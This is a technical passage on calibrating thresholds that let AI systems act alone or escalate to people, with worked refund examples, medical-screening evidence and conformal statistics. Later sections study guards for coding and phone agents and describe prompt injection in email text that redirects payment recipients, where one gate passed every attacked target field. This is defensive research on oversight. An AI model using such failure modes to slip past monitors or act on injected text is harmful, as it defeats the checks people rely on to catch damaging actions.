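A risk–coverage curve plots the autonomous error rate against the autonomous share as the threshold rises. The refund firm's curve is flat across band A and then climbs, most steeply in band D. Under a limit α on the autonomous error rate, the largest share the firm can automate is at the last point where the curve is at or below α.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average error rate over all possible shares. The area under the refund firm's curve is about 0.48%. Escalating requests at random would give a flat curve and an area of 2.45%, and a perfect ranking would give about 0.03%. Franc and colleagues interpret the area as the expected error rate when someone picks the required share at random. A firm with one contract cares about only one part of the curve, so a model with a larger area can still be the better choice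 if its curve is lower near the limit.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* reports results for a guard that decides whether a coding agent's actions may run. The area under the risk-coverage curve was 0.374 when Anthropic's Haiku model scored the actions and 0.351 when its Sonnet model did. Random selection would have given about 0.66, because 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking. Both models ranked the actions usefully, but neither came close to the level at which a firm would let the agent run unattended on a set this hard.

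A model that is poor overall can still handle some cases safely. *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies how to label a dataset by machine while keeping the share of wrong labels below a limit. One test used points on two concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, so the best straight-line classifier mislabels half of them. Such a classifier could still label about 25% of the points within an error tolerance of 1% by using a confidence threshold. A procedure that labelled the easy points, removed them and trained a new classifier on the rest labelled nearly all of them within the tolerance. It may need a large number of human-checked examples, because the threshold depends on an estimate of p(x).

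### Unequal harms

If errors differ in harm, the firm can replace p(x) with the expected harm h(x) and α with the highest acceptable average harm, H. The same derivation gives the rule h(x) ≤ H + 1/λ. If requests also differ in the staff time they save, v(x), and the firm wants to maximize the time saved, the rule becomes h(x) ≤ H + v(x)/λ. The firm can then accept more expected harm on a request that would take a reviewer 20 minutes than on one that would take a minute.

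Unequal harms can also change the answer the system should propose. Suppose wrongly refusing a refund does $100 of harm and wrongly paying one does $20. If a request is 70% likely to deserve refusal, the expected harm is $30 for refusing and $14 for paying, so the system should propose payment even though refusal is more likely to be correct.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* assigns a penalty of 50 for letting an action run that should have been blocked, 5 for one that needed approval and 0 for one that was safe. Escalating an action that is safe or should be blocked carries a penalty of 1. If an action must be one of those two, the guard should therefore let it run only if the chance that it should be blocked is below 2%. For the Haiku guard, the policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything. According to the paper, this result comes from the choice of 50, and a less extreme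 ratio would move the threshold.

When the parties can't agree on such costs, they can set additional limits instead. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) uses two separate limits on how often the system abstains. The parties still have to choose these limits, and may disagree about them as they did about the costs.

### Separate limits for groups

The overall error rate can meet the limit even when one group's rate is much higher. Suppose 800 of the firm's 8,833 autonomous requests come from customers who write in a second language, and 40 of the 88 expected errors fall on them. Their error rate is 5%, while everyone else's is 0.6%, and the firm still meets its 1% limit. The optimisation does not prevent this, because it allows low error rates in some groups to offset high rates in others.

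A separate limit for each group g prevents low error in one group from offsetting high error in another. The constraint E[a(x)(p(x) − α)] ≤ 0 must then hold within each group, and each group has its own multiplier λ_g and threshold α + 1/λ_g. The firm can also set separate limits for classes of decision, such as refusals and payments. Separate limits cannot raise the maximum total share of automated decisions, because any gate that meets α in every group also meets it on average.

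Applying the same error limit to every group usually means automating a different share of each group's decisions. Second-language customers would have fewer errors to complain about, but more of them would wait for a member of staff. If the wait is long, they may reasonably see this as worse service. Changing the threshold can't raise this group's autonomous share without adding errors. That requires a model that understands their requests better.

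Thresholds can also differ between groups because the groups have different needs. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* sets separate thresholds for inpatients and outpatients, using the slope of the curve of disease detected against the share of X-rays that raise an alert. This slope is the extra disease found for each extra alert, which makes it a shadow price measured from data.

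### Learning to defer

Reviewers also make mistakes, which the rules so far do not account for. In learning-to-defer methods, the gate compares the machine's chance of error, p(x), with the reviewer's on the same case, q(x). To minimise total errors, the gate acts when p(x) ≤ q(x). To maximise the autonomous share under a limit on the end-to-end error rate, it acts when p(x) − q(x) ≤ 1/λ.

Suppose staff get 2% of requests wrong in every band and the end-to-end limit is 1%. Escalating everything would produce 200 errors a day and break the limit. Automating bands A and B reduces the total to 85, because the model is more accurate than the staff on those requests. The limit then allows 15 more errors. Automating a band C request adds an average of 0.02 errors, so the firm can automate 750 of them, bringing the automated share to 82.5%.

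A limit that counts only autonomous errors can result in escalating cases that staff get wrong more often than the model does. If staff got 6% of band C wrong, perhaps because those requests are ambiguous, escalating the whole band would lower the autonomous error rate but give customers 90 wrong answers a day instead of the model's 60.

In an older study of German breast screening, software alone detected 84.6% of cancers and an average unaided radiologist detected 87.2%, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*. When the software cleared exams it rated normal with high confidence and assisted radiologists with the rest, together they detected 89.8%, with fewer false alarms than either alone. This result combines clearing with assistance, so it does not show how much of the gain came from sending each case to the better reader.

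The difficulty is estimating q(x), which requires cases that the model and the firm's staff have both decided independently, with a trustworthy answer to compare them against. Breast screening often has such records because two radiologists read each exam, whereas most refund requests get one decision. Reviewers' error rates also change with their workload, so the gate's escalations can make q(x) worse.

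### Autonomous reading of medical images

Medical screening gives the clearest evidence on these choices, since most images are normal and radiologists are scarce. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran Vara, a commercial system, on about a million exams taken between 2004 and 2021 in Norway's national breast screening programme. Two radiologists had already read each exam, so the researchers could count how many of the 5,977 screen-detected cancers Vara would have cleared as normal at each threshold.

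| Share of exams cleared | Screen-detected cancers missed | Missed per 10,000 cleared | Extra exams cleared per extra missed cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 0.4 | 24,200 |
| 70% | 107 | 1.5 | 2,370 |
| 80% | 200 | 2.5 | 1,090 |
| 90% | 423 | 4.6 | 460 |

The last column, calculated from the study's counts, shows how many more exams radiologists would be spared for each additional missed cancer. The programme would miss very few cancers by automatically clearing the first half of the exams, but raising the share cleared from 80% to 90% would miss one more cancer for every 460 exams spared.

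A 1% limit on wrong reports would be useless here. Software that called every mammogram normal would meet it, because only 0.77% of the exams belonged to women with a cancer found at screening or before the next screening. A screening programme needs to limit the share of cancers missed. If it accepted missing 2% of the cancers that radiologists now find, it could let software clear 70% of exams, because clearing that share missed 1.8% of those cancers.

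Twelve of those 107 missed cancers had looked at least moderately suspicious to both radiologists. The chance that the system scored a randomly chosen exam with cancer above one without cancer ranged from 0.896 to 0.937 across the ten centres, so a national threshold could miss a larger share of cancers in some places than in others.

A prospective trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested automatic clearance of low-risk mammograms on 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that each exam went through both a standard strategy, in which two radiologists read it as usual, and an AI strategy. In the AI strategy, software called Transpara cleared low-risk exams and two radiologists read the rest with its help. This cut readings by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. It also raised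 the share of women recalled for further tests from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about 220 more women.

ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers, while 54 were missed without AI. Ten of the 11 had been noticed by only one of the two radiologists in the standard reading. The trial is stronger evidence than a retrospective study because it used current patients and a threshold chosen beforehand. But the extra cancers must have been found in the exams that radiologists read with AI support, since the software cleared the rest, and a clinic could adopt that support without letting software clear any exams. The extra detections and recalls occurred only with ordinary digital mammography. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, both rates stayed stable while readings still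 fell by 65.5%.

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study in which Sarah Verboom and colleagues used a model's estimate of its own uncertainty to decide when to rely on its estimate of the probability of cancer. They set the thresholds on half of 41,469 past exams and tested them on the other half. The software decided 38% of exams alone, with detection and recall close to those of two radiologists. Its uncertainty estimate was more often high for younger women with dense breasts, so they would benefit less from any gain in speed. The software also made about 19% of recalls alone, and Verboom suggested that patients might find it more acceptable if radiologists checked those.

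Clearing chest X-rays is harder because the software must rule out dozens of conditions. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026), software read 63,083 X-rays at five British hospital sites over a year without affecting patients' care. It classified 12,422 of them (20%) as normal. About 6% of those classifications differed from the radiologists' reports. Experts reviewed these disagreements, excluded cases in which another program had mislabelled a report, and found 31 clinically significant misses. That is 0.25% of the X-rays classified as normal, which is the rate that matters to a patient with an automated report. The abstract's miss rate of 0.05% is a share of all the X-rays.

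The share of chest X-rays that software can clear depends heavily on who the patients are. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. The share cleared ran from 15% to 53% among hospital patients and from 43% to 99.8% in the general population, where fewer people are ill. In the study at 99.8%, which covered more than a million X-rays, only 0.1% of the cleared X-rays were abnormal, but the software missed a third of all the abnormal ones. The review concludes that the technology is ready for clinical use, but only two of the 11 studies were prospective, and the review's own team ran the only large study done under real conditions.

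Where to set the threshold again depends on shadow prices. HCPLive's *AI tool can rule out unremarkable pathology on chest x ray* describes a Danish study that tested one tool on 1,961 hospital X-rays. When its sensitivity was lowered from 99.9% to 99%, the tool cleared about 165 more normal X-rays and missed 11 more abnormal ones. At 98%, it cleared only another 41 and missed another 12. A hospital would need a strong reason to go from 99% to 98%.

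Some hospitals cannot choose which decisions to automate because the manufacturer fixes the system's threshold. In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, the manufacturer had set the threshold at 50 out of 100 and did not expose scores at or below it, so the researchers could not test another. A buyer that wants to set its own error limit should require access to the scores.

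The law can set the share of autonomous decisions to zero, whatever the curve looks like. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) explains that British radiation rules require a human to sign off each report, even though one product, from Oxipit, has European certification to report normal chest X-rays autonomously. According to ScreenPoint Medical, Transpara's certification does not cover autonomous use. Vara may be further ahead. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that a European certificate issued in September 2026 lets Vara report normal mammograms without a radiologist in 32 countries.

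## Proving an error limit from a finite sample

The threshold rule needs each request's probability of error, but the refund firm has only a sample of past requests that people have checked. If the firm tries many thresholds and keeps the highest one whose sample error rate is under 1%, it will tend to pick one whose sample error rate is low by chance and whose true rate may exceed the limit. Suppose 20 thresholds all have true error rates just above the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test it should fail. If the tests were independent, at least one threshold would pass 64% of the time. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general formula, 1 − (1 − δ)^N for N tests that each have a probability δ of wrongly passing, which approaches 1 as N grows. Thresholds on a single score share most of their data,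 so the firm's figure would be lower than 64%, but its choice would still be biased toward thresholds that did well by chance.

### How many checks a limit needs

The simplest proof concerns one gate, fixed before anyone looks at the sample. The firm draws 300 of the gate's decisions at random, and a person checks each one. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. If the firm finds none, it can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, if m checks find no errors, the limit b at confidence 1 − δ satisfies (1 − b)^m = δ. At 95% confidence, b is roughly 3/m, so a limit of 0.1% needs about 3,000 checks without an error.

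A good gate will often fail this test. With bands A and B automated, the firm's true autonomous error rate is 0.47%, and the chance of 300 checks without an error is only about 25%. The same binomial calculation can allow for some errors if the sample is larger. Supporting a 1% limit takes 473 checks with one error and 628 with two. With 2,000 checks, the firm could find up to 12 errors and still support the limit, and the chance of this result with this gate is about 85%. A gate with a true rate of 0.9% would need far more checks, because it is much harder to distinguish from one that exceeds the limit.

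### Selection with guaranteed risk

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) shows how to search for a threshold and still have a valid proof. The procedure takes a trained model, a risk score, a sample of checked cases, an error limit and a failure probability δ. It sorts the sample by score and tries the threshold in the middle. For the cases below that threshold, it computes the highest true error rate compatible with the errors found. If this upper bound is under the limit, the procedure moves to a higher threshold, which automates more decisions. Otherwise, it moves to a lower one. Each move halves the remaining range, so a sample of 5,000 needs 13 steps.

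Each step uses a thirteenth of δ to account for the search. If the firm accepts a 5% failure probability overall, each test gets 0.38%, and proving a 1% limit takes 554 error-free checks instead of 299. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true autonomous error rate is no higher than the reported bound. That bound can be far above the target if the score ranks cases poorly, so the firm has to check it before switching the gate on.

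Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using about 5,000 images for calibration and a δ of 0.1%. With a 1% limit, the gate accepted 78.6% of a separate set of images, and the classifier got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 5% limit, the gate accepted 96.0%, and the classifier got 4.86% wrong. The error rates came this close to the limits because thousands of checked images were available and the limits were fairly loose.

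### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) introduced a more general method. For each candidate threshold, it assumes that the error rate is above α and calculates a p-value, which here is the chance of seeing so few errors among the accepted cases if the rate were exactly α. If the p-value is small enough, the method rejects the assumption and certifies the threshold.

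How small a p-value must be depends on how many thresholds the firm tries. The crudest correction requires each p-value to be below δ divided by the number of thresholds. Fixed sequence testing is usually less conservative. The firm chooses an order before seeing the data, normally from the safest threshold to the riskiest, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. This needs no further correction because it can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which has a probability of at most δ.

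With probability 1 − δ, every threshold certified this way meets the limit, so the firm can choose the one that gives the largest share of autonomous decisions. If no threshold passes, the method returns none.

We can calculate how much having only a sample limits the refund firm. Suppose people have checked a random sample of all requests, errors occur at exactly their expected rates, and testing starts with all of band A. The firm must show with 95% confidence that the autonomous error rate is at most 1%.

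| Requests checked | Largest autonomous share certified |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% |
| 4,000 | 81% |
| 40,000 | 86% |
| True error rates known | 88.3% |

The first few thousand checks add the most to the share that can be certified. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 checks adds about 21 percentage points, and the next 36,000 add five. No sample would be large enough to certify the full 88.3%, because the true error rate at that share is exactly 1%.

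Learn then Test can also enforce several limits at once, such as one for refusals and another for payments. The p-value for a threshold is then the largest of the p-values for the separate limits. The method also works when the error rate sometimes falls as the threshold rises, which can happen to the autonomous error rate when the score ranks a safe group behind a risky one.

### Conformal risk control

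Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a simpler rule with a weaker promise. It needs a sample of n checked cases, a score, a limit α, and a loss for each case that can only grow as the threshold rises. For the refund firm, the loss is 1 if the gate automates a request and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. The firm picks the highest threshold for which

(autonomous errors in the sample + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

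The 1 added to the numerator counts the next request as an error, so the chance that this request is both automated and wrong is at most α. With 4,000 checked requests and a 1% limit, the rule allows up to 39 errors. At the expected rates, the firm can then automate about 90% of requests, almost exactly the most it could automate under this limit if it knew the true error rates.

This method is more efficient, but its guarantee holds only on average over all the samples the firm might have drawn. The firm draws one sample and may use the resulting threshold for months. If that sample happened to contain few errors, the threshold will be too high throughout. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on outlining polyps in images of the gut, using 1,000 random splits of the data and a 10% limit on the share of each polyp missed. The average share missed over the splits was 9.87%, with a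 standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit, although part of that spread comes from the small test sets.

To be 95% confident about its own sample, the refund firm could tolerate only 29 errors in 4,000 requests, and its autonomous share would fall from 90% to about 85%. A regulator that licenses thousands of separately calibrated gates might accept the average guarantee, since lucky and unlucky samples would roughly cancel out. A hospital with one gate would want the stronger guarantee, as would a customer whose contract requires proof with 95% confidence.

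Conformal risk control in this form also limits the overall error rate, whereas Learn then Test and Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure can limit the error rate among autonomous decisions. Chen and Li (2026) draw the same distinction in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*. They calibrated a language model to submit or withhold its answers to mathematics problems, with a target of wrong submissions on 6.5% of all problems. In one test on hard problems under a tight limit on output length, the model submitted wrong answers to 5.8% of all problems, which met the target. But it submitted answers to only about 22% of the problems, so roughly 26% of its submitted answers were wrong.

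The firm also cannot simply put the autonomous error rate into the formula. That rate can fall as the threshold rises, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for such losses their rule can exceed the limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the approach to these cases.

### What all the guarantees assume

Each of these proofs requires the checked cases to be like the future ones. For conformal risk control, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states this condition as exchangeability, which means that the checked cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. Cases drawn independently from one unchanging population are exchangeable. Learn then Test, like Geifman and El-Yaniv, makes the stricter assumption that cases are drawn this way.

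The guarantee on the error limit is easy to invalidate. If a firm calibrates on the requests its staff handled, its sample consists of escalated cases, which are harder than the rest. A fraud ring that learns which claims get through the gate can change what it submits, so the population shifts in response to the gate itself. Calibrating on the data that trained the model makes the scores look better than they are. A firm that keeps adjusting its model and re-running the same test on the same sample until it passes is again selecting for luck, whatever correction it applied within each run. A firm also cannot prove from past requests that next month's will resemble them. Limits that hold under continual checking and drift need different statistics, and unbiased audits need a deliberate sampling plan.

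### Robots that ask for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied these methods to robots that plan with a language model. Their system, KnowNo, has the model write four possible next steps, adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and has the model give each option a probability. The researchers used a calibration set of 400 examples to set a cut-off low enough that the required share of the correct options would clear it. In use, KnowNo keeps every option above the cut-off. The robot acts if only one option remains and asks a person to choose if there are more.

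When a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter, an instruction to put "the bowl" in the microwave should leave two options and so trigger a question. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the lowest probability given to any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole task. To deal with the averaging problem, Ren and colleagues tightened the cut-off so that the promised success rate would hold for their particular calibration set with 99% probability.

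In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences. Its target success rate was 75%, and it succeeded in 74% of trials. It asked for help on 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. A comparison method kept adding options until their probabilities reached a set total. It needed help on 72% of steps and in every trial, and succeeded in 72% of trials. Without help, the robot succeeded in 38% of trials.

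The guarantee covers the plan and assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the robot can carry out any step it selects. In a second test, with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the target was 85%. The plans were right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. Applied to the refund firm, KnowNo would limit the end-to-end error rate on the assumption that the reviewers make no errors.

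The choice of language model affected the workload much more than the success rate. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which favoured some option letters regardless of the options' content, the help rate rose from 67% to 86%, while the share of correct plans stayed at 87%.

Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024) later reduced unnecessary questions. In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, the robot asks only if the things a person might mean call for different actions. If "vegetables" and "produce" go in the same bin, the robot doesn't need to ask which one the person meant. Because the method builds on Learn then Test, users can set limits on failures and on requests for help at the same time. It needed 5–30% less help than the methods it was compared with.

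*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar gate to a language model's written answers, using conformal risk control to decide whether to release, withhold or escalate each one. Calibrating the gate can require many model calls, since scoring one answer may take several. The paper therefore reuses small batches of answers by resampling them, and a variant with random weights gave steadier thresholds than the standard rule.

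### Agents that operate phones

*CORA* (Feng, Du et al., 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that tap, type and swipe on a phone. One model scores the risk of each proposed action, and a calibrated threshold determines whether the action goes ahead. A second model examines the rejected actions and recommends asking the user, trying again or stopping. An action counts as harmful if it would violate the user's goal or materially advance an unsafe outcome, such as disclosing private data or granting a permission the user did not intend.

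CORA assigns a loss of 1 to each action that is both harmful and executed, then averages the loss over all the actions the agent proposes. It therefore limits the overall error rate. Feng and colleagues describe a 1% budget as keeping harmful actions to 1% of autonomous actions, but the formula does not guarantee this.

With a budget of 5%, the calibrated gate executed 89.95% of 1,075 held-out actions. Harmful executed actions were 2.42% of all actions, or about 2.7% of those executed. Fixed thresholds chosen by hand also stayed within the budget, and the loosest executed 89.02% with 1.86% harm, so calibration added less than a percentage point to the autonomous share on this data. Unlike the hand-chosen thresholds, calibration also provides a stated reason to expect the limit to hold on similar data.

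The denominator mattered more on a set of 150 deliberately harmful tasks. Harmful executed actions were 4.37% of all steps and 5.34% of executed steps. Under a 5% limit, the agent would pass by the first measure and fail by the second. People wrote these tasks separately from the calibration data, so exchangeability did not hold and the error guarantee does not apply to these figures.

In another comparison, which varied the second model, harm reached 5.67% at the calibrated threshold, above the 5% budget. The share of actions executed was also higher, at 93.30%. A likely reason is that the second model let through some actions the gate had rejected. If so, the guarantee covered the gate but not the whole system, and a firm that lets another model overrule its gate should include those decisions in the calibration.

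### Limits for individual fields

An agent's action usually has several fields. A payment has an amount, a recipient and perhaps a note, and hidden text in an email could change any of them. Outside text may legitimately shape the note, but it should never determine who gets the money. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows that a limit on the average error rate over all fields can hide a very high error rate in a rare type of field. If a type makes up a share p of all fields, an average limit of α allows an error rate of up to α/p in that type. In the paper's data, fields naming a target, such as a recipient or an account, were about 12% of the total, so an average limit of 1% could allow outside text to control about 8% of them.

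This happened in one of their tests, on a set of attacks named InjecAgent. The gate had a 10% limit on the average, and it let through corrupted values in only 2.9% of all fields, but it let through every attacked target field.

Their remedy is to run conformal risk control separately for each type of field, with its own limit and threshold. The gate can then block a suspicious recipient without rejecting the rest of the action, and either restore a trusted value or escalate. With a 1% limit on target fields, violations stayed between 0.0% and 0.3% across six language models, but the gate's utility on legitimate work was only 9.4–14.9%. One single-threshold alternative reached up to 43% utility but let violations reach up to 21.2%. The risk score had partial access to the attacker's text, which no real system would have, so a deployed gate would probably face a worse trade-off.

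Separate limits also need separate samples. Because of the rule's added 1, even a sample without errors cannot support a limit below 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit takes at least 99 checked fields of each type. Target fields were common enough. Errors would do the most damage in fields holding passwords and other credentials, but these appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set and sometimes not at all. That was too few to support a separate 1% limit, so Rahman and colleagues had to pool them with other high-risk fields.

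An error limit for each type of field can still be misleading if attacks are rare, because the error rate's denominator includes fields that nobody attacked. If attackers targeted one recipient field in 200, a 1% limit would hold even if every attack succeeded. The problem did not show up in these tests because 85% to 94% of target fields were under attack, but attacks would be much rarer in ordinary email traffic. A firm worried about attacks should limit the share of attacks that succeed.

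### When no useful threshold can pass

Sometimes the limit is out of reach however cleverly the firm tests. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a lower bound on escalation. Let μ be the model's error rate with everything automated. Even if the gate managed to escalate only wrong answers, it would have to escalate at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all cases to bring the autonomous error rate down to α. For the refund firm, with μ at 2.45% and α at 1%, this is 1.5%, so no gate could automate more than 98.5% of requests. The firm's actual maximum of 88.3% is ten points lower because its score ranks requests imperfectly. For a set of factual questions called NQ Open, which the tested models got wrong 80.4% of the time on average, a 10% limit requires escalating at least 78.2% of questions. A firm can estimate μ before it builds a gate at all, and a high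 value tells it to improve the model first.

If the score carries no information, as with the model that rated every request at 2.45%, the gate has to escalate every request whenever μ is above α.

Kotte ran 716 combinations of model, dataset, risk score and limit, using six openly available models on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. At limits below 20%, the best of three statistical tests certified a threshold in 80 of them, or 11%. When only a tenth of the data was available for calibration, the best test certified a threshold in 4.2%. The models were small by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones would have a lower μ and pass more often. But the formula would still apply, and customers tend to ask for limits much stricter than 20%.

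The choice of statistical bound can matter as much as the data. The Hoeffding bound, the most basic of Kotte's three, works for any loss between 0 and 1 but does not account for how rare errors are. At 90% confidence, it needs about 15,000 cases without an error to support a 1% limit. The exact binomial calculation, which applies when each answer is simply right or wrong, needs 230. A firm that uses the Hoeffding bound for refund decisions could escalate nearly all of them unnecessarily.

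Kotte also applied thresholds calibrated on one dataset to another, for tasks where μ was above the limit. The autonomous error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 such transfers, even though the calibration procedure was valid on the original data.

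## Checking the limit continuously while the system runs

A certificate from a fixed sample applies to one gate, tested once, on one population of cases. In a running system, staff look at the error count every week, engineers update the model, and the cases drift.

Repeated testing makes a gate that exceeds its error limit more likely to pass, even if nothing else changes. Suppose a gate has a true autonomous error rate of 1.2% under a 1% limit. It has a 2.7% chance of getting through 300 checks without an error, so it would rarely pass a single test. But if the refund firm draws 300 new checks every two weeks and accepts the first clean result, the gate has about an even chance of passing within a year.

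Updating the model can change the scores too, and a test calibrated on the old scores does not carry over to the new ones (Khosravi and Huo, 2026, *Conformal Selective Acting*). Drift can even result from success, as when fraudsters adapt to the gate. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) cites the argument that an effective model ought to change the world it works in.

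Guarantees differ in when they hold. A fixed-time guarantee, such as the one from Learn then Test, covers a single analysis of a sample whose size the firm chose in advance. A long-run guarantee covers the average error rate over a long enough stretch, however the cases change, but not the rate in any particular week. An anytime guarantee holds at every point in the firm's own stream of decisions, so the firm can check after each decision and choose whether to stop or continue.

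### Steering the long-run average

Long-run methods raise the threshold slightly after each good outcome and lower it by much more after each error. Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced the idea in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* for forecasts given as ranges, such as a range for the volatility of a share price. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, widens the range after it misses the true value and narrows it after it contains the true value. They tested it on 12 stocks, aiming for ranges that contained the true value 90% of the time. The adaptive method performed well on all 12, while a method with fixed settings strayed far from the target on some, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

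Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same kind of update directly to decisions:

new threshold = old threshold + η(α − error)

For the refund firm, the error is 1 for a wrong autonomous decision and 0 otherwise. The step size η determines how fast the threshold moves. Under a 1% limit, one error lowers the threshold as much as 99 requests without an error raise it. If errors kept exceeding one per 100 requests, the threshold would fall until the gate escalated everything. This holds for any sequence of requests, even one that an adversary chooses.

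The guarantee includes a fixed allowance for extra errors. After t requests, the number of autonomous errors is at most

αt + (starting threshold − safe threshold)/η + K

The safe threshold is low enough to keep errors within the limit, and K is the number of steps it needs to take effect. A robot may need several steps to change course, but the refund firm can escalate the next request, so its K is 1. Suppose the scores are predicted probabilities of error, the threshold starts at 4%, and the only threshold certain to be safe is zero, which escalates everything.

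| Step size η | Extra errors allowed | Most errors in the first 1,000 requests | Highest error rate over 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 9 | 19 | 1.01% |
| 0.0005 | 81 | 91 | 1.08% |
| 0.00005 | 801 | 811 | 1.80% |

All the extra errors can come at the start. If a fraud ring found a false claim that always scored near zero, the firm would pay about 800 of these claims in a row at the smallest step size before the gate closed. The long-run error rate could still be near 1%. A larger step shortens such a run but makes the threshold jump after every error. Adaptive conformal inference also allows extra errors. With the step size that Gibbs and Candès used and their 10% target for misses, it allows up to 181 extra misses, enough for a miss rate of 28% over the first 1,000 forecasts.

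This rule limits the error rate across all requests, because an escalated request counts as a good outcome. After a run of errors, the threshold therefore starts to rise again while staff are still handling every request, even if the model has not improved.

An average can also be the wrong thing to control. In one simulation by Lekeufack and colleagues, a robot had to cross an area full of recorded pedestrians while keeping an average distance of at least two metres from people. A robot can meet that target and still hit someone, and this one collided with people when the step size was too small.

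Holding the average error rate very close to the limit makes decisions worse, even when the cases are stable. Over a million decisions at a true rate of exactly 1%, chance alone typically moves the error count by about 100 either side of 10,000. A controller that has to hold the count closer than that must escalate requests it should automate after a run of bad luck, and automate requests it should escalate after a run of good luck. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that this loss appears once the permitted deviation of the average has to shrink faster than 1/√T over T decisions. The loss disappears if only one side of the permitted range is tight, as it is for the refund firm, which has no minimum number of errors to meet.

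Later methods react faster, but the basic guarantee is much the same. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) still guarantees only the long-run average. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds bounds for shorter periods, but these also require error rates to change smoothly with the settings.

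### Evidence as a betting account

For an anytime guarantee, the firm needs evidence that stays valid however often it looks. It can get this by tracking the balance of an imaginary gambler who bets that the gate is within its limit. The balance starts at 1 and changes each time someone checks an autonomous decision. With a 1% limit and a stake of 0.5, each correct decision multiplies the balance by 1.005 and each error multiplies it by 0.505.

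This bet is fair when the true error rate is exactly 1%, because 0.99 × 1.005 + 0.01 × 0.505 = 1. The account shrinks on average at any higher rate, so a large balance is evidence that the gate is safe. Statisticians call this kind of account an e-process.

By Ville's inequality, if the gate's error rate is at or above the limit, the account has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, no matter how long the betting goes on. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) illustrates this with a gambler who starts with one unit of capital and has little chance of ever winning all of the casino's. For a failure probability δ of 5%, the firm can therefore certify the gate as soon as the account reaches 20 times its starting value. If the firm commits in advance to a last day of monitoring, it can use a lower threshold, according to *The Exact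 Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), but it may lose the guarantee if it continues past that day.

The gambler's account reaches 20 after about 600 correct decisions in a row, and one error wipes out the gains from about 137 correct decisions. With bands A and B automated, the firm's true error rate is 0.47%, and certification would typically take about 1,700 checks, or 11 days at 150 audits a day. The one-off test in the previous section needed only 299 error-free checks. The gambler can match that figure by staking the entire account each time, but then a single error empties the account permanently.

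The right stake depends on the gate's true error rate. At a stake of 0.5, the account tends to grow only if that rate is below about 0.72%. A gate with an error rate of 0.9% also complies with the limit, but proving it would take a stake of about 0.1 and roughly 57,000 checks.

The firm also needs to know when a gate is no longer safe. Timans and colleagues use accounts that work the other way, growing with errors and shrinking with correct decisions. Suppose each error multiplies the account by 2.98 and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.98. If the error rate jumps to 3% on the first day, the account reaches the alarm level of 20 after about 230 checks. If the gate stays within its limit, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole time it runs. However, an unsafe gate is not guaranteed to set off the alarm by a given date, so the absence of an alarm does not prove that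 the gate is safe.

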